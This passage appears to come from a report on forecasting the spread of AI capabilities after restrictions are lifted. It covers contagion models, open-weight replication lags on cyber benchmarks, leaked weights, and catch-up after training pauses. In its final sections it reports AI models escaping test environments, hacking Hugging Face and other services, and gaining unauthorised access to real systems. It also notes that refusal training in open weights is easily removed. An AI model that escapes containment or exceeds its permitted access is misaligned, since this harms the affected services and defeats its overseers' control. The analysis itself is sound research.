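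A separate test provides some evidence about contagion. The researchers shuffled the timestamps of the mentions 1,000 times, while keeping each agent in the communities where it had posted. If agents pick up topics from one another, the real timing should show more of a pattern than the shuffled versions. It did for benign capabilities (p = 0.005) and dual-use ones (p < 0.001), but not for risky capabilities, the group closest to misuse (p = 0.993).

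Timing alone can't identify the cause. A news story or a software release could prompt many agents to mention the same tool on the same day, and agents whose owners gave them similar instructions might raise similar topics. Moltbook was also new, so mentions of almost anything would have been rising. The study measures talk about capabilities, but an agent that mentions an exploit may be unable to carry it out. The study offers no usable estimate of how fast misuse would spread after a restriction ends.

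### Firms that adopt AI

*Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies* (Dahlke, Beck and colleagues, 2024) studied AI adoption among companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The researchers used a language model to analyze 1.1 million company websites in early 2022, classing a firm as an adopter if its site showed real knowledge of AI, for instance in its products or staff. About 1.5% of firms were adopters. For 380,805 firms, the researchers also used links between websites to map business ties.

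Firms were more likely to have adopted AI if others in their region or industry had. When the adoption rate elsewhere in the region was 5 percentage points higher, a firm's probability of having adopted AI was about 1 point higher, a large difference given the average of 1.5%. The association with the industry's rate was about as strong. Firms linked to others with real AI knowledge were also more likely to have adopted it, particularly when both firms linked to each other. Mutual links to firms that only wrote about AI made no detectable difference.

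The largest effect in the study, 0.26, is that of a firm's number of connections in the network of AI-related firms. It is not directly comparable with the other effects because it is the effect of going from no connections to as many as the best-connected firm has, and the average firm is very close to zero on that scale.

The contagion measures add little to what a firm's own characteristics explain. The pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit, is 0.207 with size, age, innovativeness, location and industry in the model. It rises to 0.215 with adoption nearby, 0.225 with direct links and 0.245 with the firm's position in the AI network. Dahlke and colleagues call their results correlational. The data are mainly a single snapshot, so a firm may have formed its AI links after adopting, and similar firms tend to link to each other anyway. A smaller Swiss survey found similar associations, but it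 can't rule out these explanations either.

Adopters also formed a fairly closed group at the edge of the wider business network. If that pattern persists, forecasters can infer little about how soon other firms will adopt a model from its release to firms that already use AI. But the snapshot predates ChatGPT, and Dahlke and colleagues note that ready-made language models need less expertise.

Skills may explain some of the clustering. *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms* (Garbers and Gregory, 2026) found that the share of AI-active firms in its European data rose from 1% in 2016 to 12% in 2024, and that workforce skills were a key driver. Growth accelerated markedly after 2022. ChatGPT came out in November of that year, so a product launch that reached every firm at once explains the acceleration at least as well as firms copying each other.

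### Differences from disease

People choose whether to adopt a product based partly on its price and terms, so a developer can immediately change how fast a model spreads by charging for what had been free. People also plan ahead. They may put off subscribing to a rival if they expect a restriction to end next week, or never come back if they expect another suspension. A forecast should specify the assumed terms of the model's return, and a rate estimated under other terms needs adjusting.

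An epidemic usually starts with a few cases, but when a restriction is lifted, the news reaches people everywhere on the same day. Use can therefore grow fastest in the first hours and slow down from then on. Forecasters will underestimate use in the first week if they expect a slow start, and overestimate use in the second month if they extrapolate from the first week as if each user were recruiting others.

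Measles spreads only through exposure to the virus, but people can work out a jailbreak on their own, and developers can build an equivalent model without access to the original. A forecast of spread after restrictions are lifted should therefore include cases that arise independently, like those in the SIS examples, whatever the estimated reproduction number.

In an SIR model, people who recover can't be infected again, which is true of most people who have had measles. People who stop using an AI model can start again in a minute, so earlier use doesn't shrink the pool of potential users, and former users are often the first to return. A developer can, however, give a hosted model something like immunity to one jailbreak by blocking it for every user at once, which no vaccine can do for a population. Old case counts are then a poor guide to the reopened product, at least until someone finds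 another method.

New models replace old ones within months, so the demand that builds up for a restricted model fades. If 5% of the people waiting for it switch to something newer each week, a third will have gone after eight weeks. Fable 5 lost demand to Opus 5 in this way. Forecasting use of a developer's best available model is safer than forecasting use of a particular version, unless the question specifies one.

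An AI tool can become more useful as more people use it, because colleagues share prompts and other companies build software around it, whereas a case of flu doesn't get worse because others already have it. The final market m can then grow, but the Bass model treats it as fixed. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, model technologies whose markets expand as related technologies develop, so that growth resumes after a plateau. Their model is theoretical, but it suggests that a ceiling estimated before a long restriction may be too low afterwards. When computing capacity is short, additional users can instead make the tool less useful by slowing the service for everyone else.

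Defenders also adopt AI models, and a model that helps attackers find security flaws also helps software owners repair them. Suppose attempted attacks double after restrictions are lifted, while repairs cut the success rate by 60%. Successful attacks then fall by 20%, even though a count of attempts would show a surge. If the repairs take three months, successful attacks double first and fall later. Giving vetted defenders access before the public, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing, allows them time to make repairs, so a forecast should account for how long they have had the model.

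One skilled group can do more harm than thousands of ordinary misusers. Some patients also infect far more people than others, but cases of misuse differ in how much damage they do as well as in how far they spread. If five groups are capable of a major attack after access returns, and each has a 1% chance of carrying one out in any month, the chance of at least one attack within a year is 45%. Doubling the number of petty misusers doesn't change that. Forecasting severe harm therefore requires estimates of how many groups are capable and how likely they are to act, which a reproduction number doesn't provide.

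### Where the comparison still helps

The disease comparison works best for things that people pass to one another, such as jailbreak prompts. A developer can estimate a reproduction number directly by tracing who got a prompt from whom, much as health officials trace contacts. The reasoning about why infections rebound after a temporary restriction also applies.

A Bass model with a modest q is a sensible starting point for ordinary adoption, with q raised only if data on individuals support it. The 11% multiplier among Manhattan doctors is one reason to start low, although AI tools may spread more readily between colleagues than drugs do between doctors.

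A developer that reopens access in stages could measure contagion far better than is possible from past adoption curves. It would admit teams in random order, then check whether, among the teams still waiting, those whose business partners got in early apply sooner than those whose partners didn't. Because the order is random, similarity between partners can't explain a difference, and neither can advertising or news, which reach both groups alike.

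## Add open weights and independent replication

A developer that restricts a model doesn't fully control when the capability becomes available, because someone else may release an equal model first. Two clocks start when the developer announces the model. One stops when the developer lifts the restriction. The other stops when anyone publishes open weights that perform as well on a stated test. If D is the length of the restriction and L is the replication lag,

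delay in availability = the smaller of D and L

With a lag of six months, a three-month restriction delays the capability by three months, but a twelve-month restriction delays it by only six.

The developer chooses D but can only estimate L. Suppose L is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 7 months. Extending a restriction from 3 months to 4 then delays the capability by an extra month. Extending it from 5 to 6 adds half a month on average, and extending it from 6 to 7 adds an average of five days. Extending it past 7 months adds nothing.

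L also shrinks as more developers try to catch up, because it depends only on the fastest one. If a developer is equally likely to take any time between 4 and 12 months, the average is 8 months. With three such developers working independently, the fastest takes 6 months on average. Real developers read the same research and compete for the same chips, so their times are correlated and the reduction is smaller.

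If a restriction begins after a model's release, it can delay the capability's spread only by what remains of the lag L. For example, suspending a five-month-old model whose lag is six months delays the capability by at most one month. No open-weight model is known to have matched Fable 5 during its suspension of under three weeks, so the capability became available again only when the suspension was lifted.

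### How AISI measured the lag

To measure a replication lag, researchers give an open-weight model and several older closed models the same tests. They find the closed model with the closest results and count the months between the two releases. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute did this for hacking skills. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

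AISI used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering or exploiting a known flaw. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners and 8 require an expert. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, from five months earlier.

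Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would take 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier even then.

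AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the tasks because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall on a range because it plans badly over long periods, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. The ranges have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alerts. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its setup to get the best out of them.

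The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A capability can therefore become much cheaper to use repeatedly when an open-weight model reproduces it.

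AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps in cyber capability it saw in April 2026 from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched all came out before those jumps.

### Other estimates and why they differ

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also tested GLM-5.2. It found that the model's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, but its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, a lag of six months.

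Epoch AI, a research organisation, found the opposite order, with open-weight models lagging further on cyber than on general capabilities. Its general index, which combines many kinds of test, puts them about 4 months behind the best closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matches the score the best closed models had reached on Epoch's cyber index 6 to 7 months earlier.

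The Russian security firm Positive Technologies and ITMO University give a wider range for the lag on cyber tasks, 5 to 13 months, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an earlier estimate than any of these, from Epoch AI in 2024, that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task.

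| Source | Open-weight model | Measured on | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January–September 2025 | Cyber, internal tests | 6–10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | 4–5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall capabilities | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Leading open-weight models | General index | About 4 |
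| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 |
| Positive Technologies | Various | Cyber tasks | 5–13 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long attacks.

The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. An open-weight model that is four months behind on its release day is six months behind two months later, because the closed model it matches is by then six months old. If a new leading open-weight model comes out every three months, each four months behind at release, the gap ranges from 4 to 7 months and averages 5.5. Two researchers who agree on the underlying facts could therefore publish different figures because they measured on different dates.

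Estimates also depend on which release date researchers use. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on sale on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Counting to the later date adds 11 days and is better for forecasting open-weight releases.

Even a careful test of a single model can support different conclusions. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. K3 also scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and it gives credit for partial progress. But K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on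 average.

K3 was well behind on these averages, but it completed the entire range in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI take this to mean that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone gives it initial access. An attacker who can repeat the attempt may care more about the best run than the average. If each run has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 65% in ten runs and 90% in 22. However, one success in ten attempts is weak evidence for a 10% success rate, and failed runs on a real network might alert the defenders.

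### Was GLM-5.3 equal to Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to vetted organisations. If open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, as AISI estimates, one would match Mythos Preview between 7 August and 7 November 2026.

A forecast based on the trend gives a much later date. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, closed models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in November 2026. If open-weight models follow the same trend 4 to 7 months behind, they would reach that level between March and June 2027.

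Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* confirms that Z.ai launched the model in August after that delay, which suggests a launch around 28 August. If GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview, the replication lag was about 4.7 months.

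In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) give Anthropic's view that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reports the supporting counts in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. GLM-5.3 also took full control of a program in 4% of 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none.

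Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in showing that open weights are dangerous, but it also has an interest in showing that its own models are ahead. The low scores are a more serious reason for doubt. Mythos Preview's 56 successes average fewer than 6 of the 41 flaws per round, while the strongest US models in the Kimi K3 assessment averaged 20. The models, the token limits or the definition of success may have differed. But if Anthropic's setup kept Mythos Preview well below its best, a tie is weaker evidence of how the two models' full abilities compare.

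Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with the newer and modestly stronger Mythos 5, but nobody had independently verified its results. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws. These scores are weak evidence that the models are equally capable because Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that the best models score about as high as the test allows. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

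Longer attacks provide the clearest evidence of a gap between GLM-5.3 and leading closed models. Irregular, an AI security firm, gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multi-stage scenarios, and it completed three of them at least once, so its success rate per run was at most 23%. Epoch AI quotes a rate of 29.2% for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark, though Irregular may have used different scenarios. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate assessments. It also reports that when Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws in open-source code, the model had reconstructed code from memory in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Some of its scores may therefore overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar software.

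The published lags don't settle the matter. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 is around four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release gives late April, after Mythos Preview was announced. Barry's estimate of 6 to 7 months gives late January or February, before the announcement. A lag measured against a trend line can also mislead here, because Mythos Preview was far above the trend, and a model four months behind the trend could still be weaker than Mythos Preview.

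Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes his earlier claim that GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures". That is too strong, given Irregular's results and Barry's index. GLM-5.3 probably matches or nearly matches Mythos Preview at building individual exploits, but not at long attacks with many dependent steps. So for exploits, the 4-to-7-month forecast was about right and the trend-based forecast was too late. For long attacks, open-weight models probably still hadn't matched Mythos Preview in the autumn.

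Fable 5, a closed model from the same line as Mythos Preview, had meanwhile gone on general sale on 9 June, 63 days after Mythos Preview was announced. It was at least as capable at ordinary programming, but its safeguards were supposed to block exploit development, so that skill remained restricted. The public therefore first got the programming ability from the developer's own release and the exploit ability from open weights.

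### Routes to an equal model

Most replication is independent training, in which a rival develops the capability without copying the restricted model. GLM-5.3 shows how quickly this can happen. Z.ai announced it only two months after releasing GLM-5.2, and performance on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled between the two models. Z.ai says in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that both models use the same base and that every gain came from post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from large amounts of text.

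Z.ai also says that cyber skill developed faster than the company expected as post-training grew. A rival that mainly wants a better programming model may therefore reproduce a dangerous skill as a side effect. A forecast that counts only developers interested in hacking would then overestimate L.

Distillation requires the restricted model's outputs, so it usually can't begin until the restriction ends. If a developer restricts a closed model for six months and distilling it takes three more, the copy is ready after nine months. Distillation can end a restriction early only if outputs leak, for example because a vetted user shares them. Safeguards also limit what a copy can learn. Someone who distils Fable 5 through normal access would collect many examples of good programming but few of exploits, unless they could bypass its classifier.

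A rival can still shorten its own training by distilling older models that are on general sale. The replication lag therefore depends on the restrictions on several models, and lifting them for one model can speed up the replication of another.

Capabilities spread fastest through leaked weights because nobody has to train a model from scratch. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights online as a torrent, which lets users share files directly with one another. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. Later in March, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 to fine-tune the smallest version, training it further on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. They combined Meta's weights with distillation from OpenAI's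 model, and anyone with the leaked files could have done the same.

A leak is a third way the delay can end. If K is the time until a leak, the delay is the smallest of D, L and K. Past lags don't help estimate K, which depends on how many people and computers hold the weights and how well the weights are protected. Meta gave approved researchers the weights themselves, whereas Glasswing partners use Mythos through Anthropic's service, so a partner cannot leak the weights in the same way.

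### Why a release can't be reversed

Restricting a hosted model again is largely pointless once an equally capable open-weight model exists, because nobody can recall published weights. Open-weight models can come with refusal training, which teaches them to turn down harmful requests, but according to AISI, people who have the weights can often undo it easily. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while the model kept most of its normal abilities.

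Licences offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it. They also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose.

Z.ai promised to reserve GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. It can enforce that on its own servers, but not when someone runs a modified copy elsewhere. Z.ai's two-week delay gave it time to test the model but could extend the replication lag by at most two weeks.

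OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model, performed about as well as an early internal version of Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, though the version that Glasswing partners received in April was much better. OpenAI could have tightened GPT-5.5's safeguards or suspended it at any time, which a developer can't do with open weights that others have already downloaded. A forecaster should therefore record separately when a capability first becomes available from a closed rival and when it first becomes available as open weights.

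### Removing skills before release

Developers can't control a model's weights after releasing them, so they may try to keep dangerous skills out of them. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company found that cyber material and tasks about finding vulnerabilities had ended up in its training data. It removed them from the middle stage of training and from reinforcement learning, but kept general programming material.

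On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these measures. The released model failed twice as often, but it still succeeded in about four out of five cases. A user could also try to restore the lost skill by fine-tuning the model on cyber data, and the test didn't measure how much that would cost.

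Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This policy would stop it from publishing a model better at hacking than any other, but not from publishing one that matches Mythos Preview. Because the fastest developer determines L, Moonshot's restraint delays an open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview only if Z.ai, DeepSeek and all other developers are slower or equally careful.

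### How people build on an open-weight model

Once the weights are public, people can download the model, run it and fine-tune it. Fine-tuned versions are a useful sign of adoption because someone had to do some work to make them. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, modelled how they accumulate on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open-weight models. They adapted a formula that Dashun Wang, Chaoming Song and Albert-László Barabási had developed in 2013 for citations of scientific papers:

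c(t) = m × (e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

Here c is the number of fine-tuned versions t months after the base model's release, and m is a scaling factor that Bhandari and colleagues set to 1. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 along an S-curve. Three parameters describe each base model:

- Immediacy (μ) sets how soon interest arrives. Φ reaches one half after e^μ months.
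- Longevity (σ) sets how slowly interest fades. A higher value spreads it over a longer period.
- Relative fitness (λ) sets how attractive the model is compared with others. The final number of fine-tuned versions is e^λ − 1.

With λ = 5, μ = 1 and σ = 1, there is about one fine-tuned version after a month, 14 after three months, 104 after a year and 147 in the end. Differentiating the formula shows that new versions appear at a rate proportional to c + m, so popular models attract more work, much as adopters attract adopters in the Bass model. But growth slows because the model gets old, whereas in the Bass model it slows because few potential adopters remain.

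Early forecasts are unreliable because the growth is exponential. Raising λ from 5 to 6 raises the final number from 147 to 402, but after one month the expected counts are 1.2 and 1.6, which no forecaster could tell apart.

Bhandari and colleagues report that the formula fits most models well. For a minority, the fitting procedure produced absurd values, including a relative fitness of 100,000 or more, which would imply more fine-tuned versions than there are atoms in the universe. They attribute these values to sudden jumps and unusual paths that the smooth curve can't fit. This is a problem for forecasting what happens after a restriction is lifted, because lifting one is the kind of event that causes a jump. Some models, such as IBM's, also had little or no early uptake but attracted significant interest some months after release.

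The paper also applies the framework to downloads. From 20 days of data, it predicted that DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, count downloads of about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face. Together, these models had 339 million downloads by March 2025. A year later, all Chinese models had 1.15 billion, including 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen family, which leaves about 208 million for all the others combined, including R1. Lambert and Brand removed anomalous spikes from their early data, which lowers their totals, but the forecast still appears to have been several times too high.

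### Why availability isn't adoption

Downloads are concentrated in a few models. Bhandari and colleagues found that 249 of 714,018 models on Hugging Face, or 0.035%, accounted for 80% of downloads. Most open-weight models therefore have almost no users, even though anyone can download them. Fine-tuning was slightly less concentrated, with 52 of 4,121 base models accounting for 80% of the fine-tuned versions. Lambert and Brand count 2.04 billion downloads of leading language models by March 2026, of which Qwen had 46% and Meta's Llama family had 23%.

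The most popular models are rarely the most capable. About three quarters of the downloads went to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which can run on modest hardware. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six other developers combined, including Z.ai and Moonshot. To stop small models from dominating the rankings, Lambert and Brand also compare each model's downloads with a target for its size. Z.ai's GLM-4.7 was well below its target, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B had 17 to 20 times its target. The first open-weight model to match a restricted model's capabilities may therefore be one that few people download.

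Paid use gives a different ranking again. On OpenRouter, the marketplace where GLM-5.2 gained traffic in June, DeepSeek's models processed 31% of open-model tokens in January 2026 and Xiaomi's processed 27%. Meta's share had fallen from 37% to zero in a year. Llama still ranked second to Qwen in cumulative downloads, with 476 million, because that count doesn't fall when people stop using a model.

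Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same model each night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one. Lambert and Brand nevertheless find that the available measures of use show the same broad trends, so downloads are a reasonable guide to which model families are becoming more widely used.

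Download counts are a poor guide to misuse because a criminal group needs only one copy of GLM-5.3, which it can get from another site or from someone who already has the files. For most dangerous uses, forecasters should therefore treat the date suitable weights appear as the start of availability, and estimate separately how many people have the skill and motive to use them.

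## Estimate the catch-up after a pause in training or a limit on chips

People can use a finished model the same day its developer reopens it, but after a pause in training the developer still has to run the training, test the result and release it, which takes weeks or months. Customers kept the existing models throughout the pause, so there is no waiting demand like that in the Bass examples. The means of making the next model can build up during a pause, though: more and faster chips, better algorithms and more training data.

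Forecasting what follows a pause therefore requires estimating how capable the next model will be and when it will arrive, compared with the models the developer would otherwise have trained.

### The overhang argument

According to the overhang argument, the public gets one large jump in capability after a pause in training instead of several small ones, with fewer chances to find problems along the way. During the pause, chip makers keep selling, data centres keep growing and researchers keep finding better methods. The first training run after a long pause can then use far more computing power than the last run before it, and use it more efficiently.

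The usual reply is that much of this progress can happen only while training is going on. Researchers find out whether an algorithm works by training models with it, and some problems appear only in large models. Developers also learn from how customers use each release, and engineers learn to run a very large cluster of chips by running a slightly smaller one. A pause prevents this learning. Computing time also can't be stored, so if a chip stands idle for six months, the work it could have done in that time is lost.

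How much developers can catch up after a pause depends mainly on what the pause forbids. If it stops only the largest training runs, researchers can keep testing ideas in small ones, but a ban on all training would stop most tests of new algorithms. The length of the pause also matters, because a company that expects to wait for years has less reason to buy chips for training. If only one developer pauses, it can restart with the research and open weights that its rivals released in the meantime.

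### A six-month pause in numbers

Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with how well the developer uses it:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency doubles when a developer needs half as much computing power to reach the same performance. In this example, physical compute grows fivefold a year, efficiency grows threefold, and the pause lasts six months. Half a year of growth is the square root of a full year's, so if both trends continue, effective compute at restart is

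√5 × √3 = 2.24 × 1.73 = 3.9 times the old level

This is full catch-up, because the developer would also have reached 3.9 without the pause.

If the pause halves algorithmic progress on the log scale, efficiency grows at √3 a year instead of 3. Over six months it then rises by a factor of 1.32, and effective compute reaches 2.24 × 1.32 = 2.9 times the old level. The developer restarts with 24% less than it would have had. To express that as a delay, compare it with the normal growth of 5 × 3 = 15 times a year:

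months behind = 12 × ln(3.87 ÷ 2.94) ÷ ln 15 = 1.2

| During the six-month pause | Effective compute at restart | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms both continue | 3.9 | 0 |
| Algorithmic progress halves | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Algorithmic progress stops | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Both halve | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Both stop | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Even if the developer catches up fully after the pause, the public sees a larger jump between models. A developer that starts a new training run every three months would normally roughly double its effective compute each time. If it skips one run because of the pause, the next run uses 3.9 times as much effective compute as the last, which is the jump that the overhang argument predicts. In this calculation, the developer doesn't end up ahead of where it would have been without the pause. It would get ahead only if the pause sped up research, for instance because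 the developer gave researchers the chips it had reserved for training.

The catch-up also depends on the conditions of the restart. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced in the summer of 2026 adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers (the computing power used to run a model). Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference, because the model has to attempt each task before it can earn a reward. If the 20% applied to an entire training run, a fixed budget would cover only 83% as much training, and the 3.9 would fall to 3.2, a loss of about three and a half weeks of growth. The actual loss is probably smaller, since not all of a run is inference.

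### How uncertain the threefold figure is

The fivefold growth in compute is at the top of Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 4 to 5 times a year for leading models. The figure for algorithms is much less certain. Epoch AI's researchers estimated the same year that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, so efficiency grows about 2.8 times a year. Their 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or growth of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. In January 2025 Amodei guessed about 4 times a year.

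If algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by 1.8 a year, effective compute after the six-month pause is 3.0 times the old level with full algorithmic progress and 2.6 times with half. If the rate is 5.3 a year, it is 5.1 times the old level with full progress and 3.4 times with half. The delay from halving algorithmic progress is less sensitive to the estimated rate, ranging from 0.8 to 1.5 months.

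*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) questions whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. It found that most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help large models more than small ones, chiefly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If new methods also help large models more, small experiments during a pause could miss some of the most valuable ones, which would support the reply to the overhang argument.

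Both that paper and Epoch AI's estimate concern pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The pauses of 2026 mostly stopped reinforcement learning, where efficiency may grow at a different rate.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued while OpenAI's largest run was on hold.

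OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model was trained on more than 100,000 graphics processors in OpenAI's largest training run to date.

The Astra model that OpenAI launched on 3 September can't have come from the large runs it had held back, which were for future versions of Astra. The dates alone might suggest stored-up progress, since the big run had restarted on 28 August. If anything, the safety work made Astra later, because OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release over several weeks.

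OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, and covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs before it restarted.

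OpenAI kept releasing products during the pause. It lists GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 47 days after training resumed. Bloomberg reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. This may not be evidence of catch-up, because OpenAI also had nearly two extra months to improve on the version it scrapped.

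### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's pause was narrower. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic was evaluating the models without cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured third-party test environment let them reach the internet. Axios reports that Anthropic then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests of them, and, for several weeks, closed its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks and earns rewards.

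Axios adds that some of the high-risk environments were still closed at the start of September, pending manual review or better monitoring tools. A model can train in other environments in the meantime, so the closure should mainly delay the skills that the closed environments teach. An overall benchmark score could easily fail to reflect that delay.

### Why these pauses don't settle the question

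At the growth rates in the example, effective compute rises by 11% in two weeks. If a two-week pause halved algorithmic progress, the developer would restart with about 2% less effective compute than it would have had without the pause, a difference too small for any public benchmark to detect. The hold on OpenAI's largest run can't have lasted more than two months, because the incident that prompted it happened in July. A two-month hold would mean a shortfall of 9%.

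If OpenAI's next models improve quickly, the improvement could come from research and smaller runs that continued during the pauses, rather than from catch-up. OpenAI also gave rapid progress in its internal research as one reason for slowing down, so rapid progress afterwards may be a continuation of that trend.

The most direct evidence is OpenAI's statement that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This supports the view that developers can't fully recover the time they lose in a pause. But OpenAI didn't say how long the delays were, and after the Hugging Face incident it had a reason to show that it was making sacrifices for safety.

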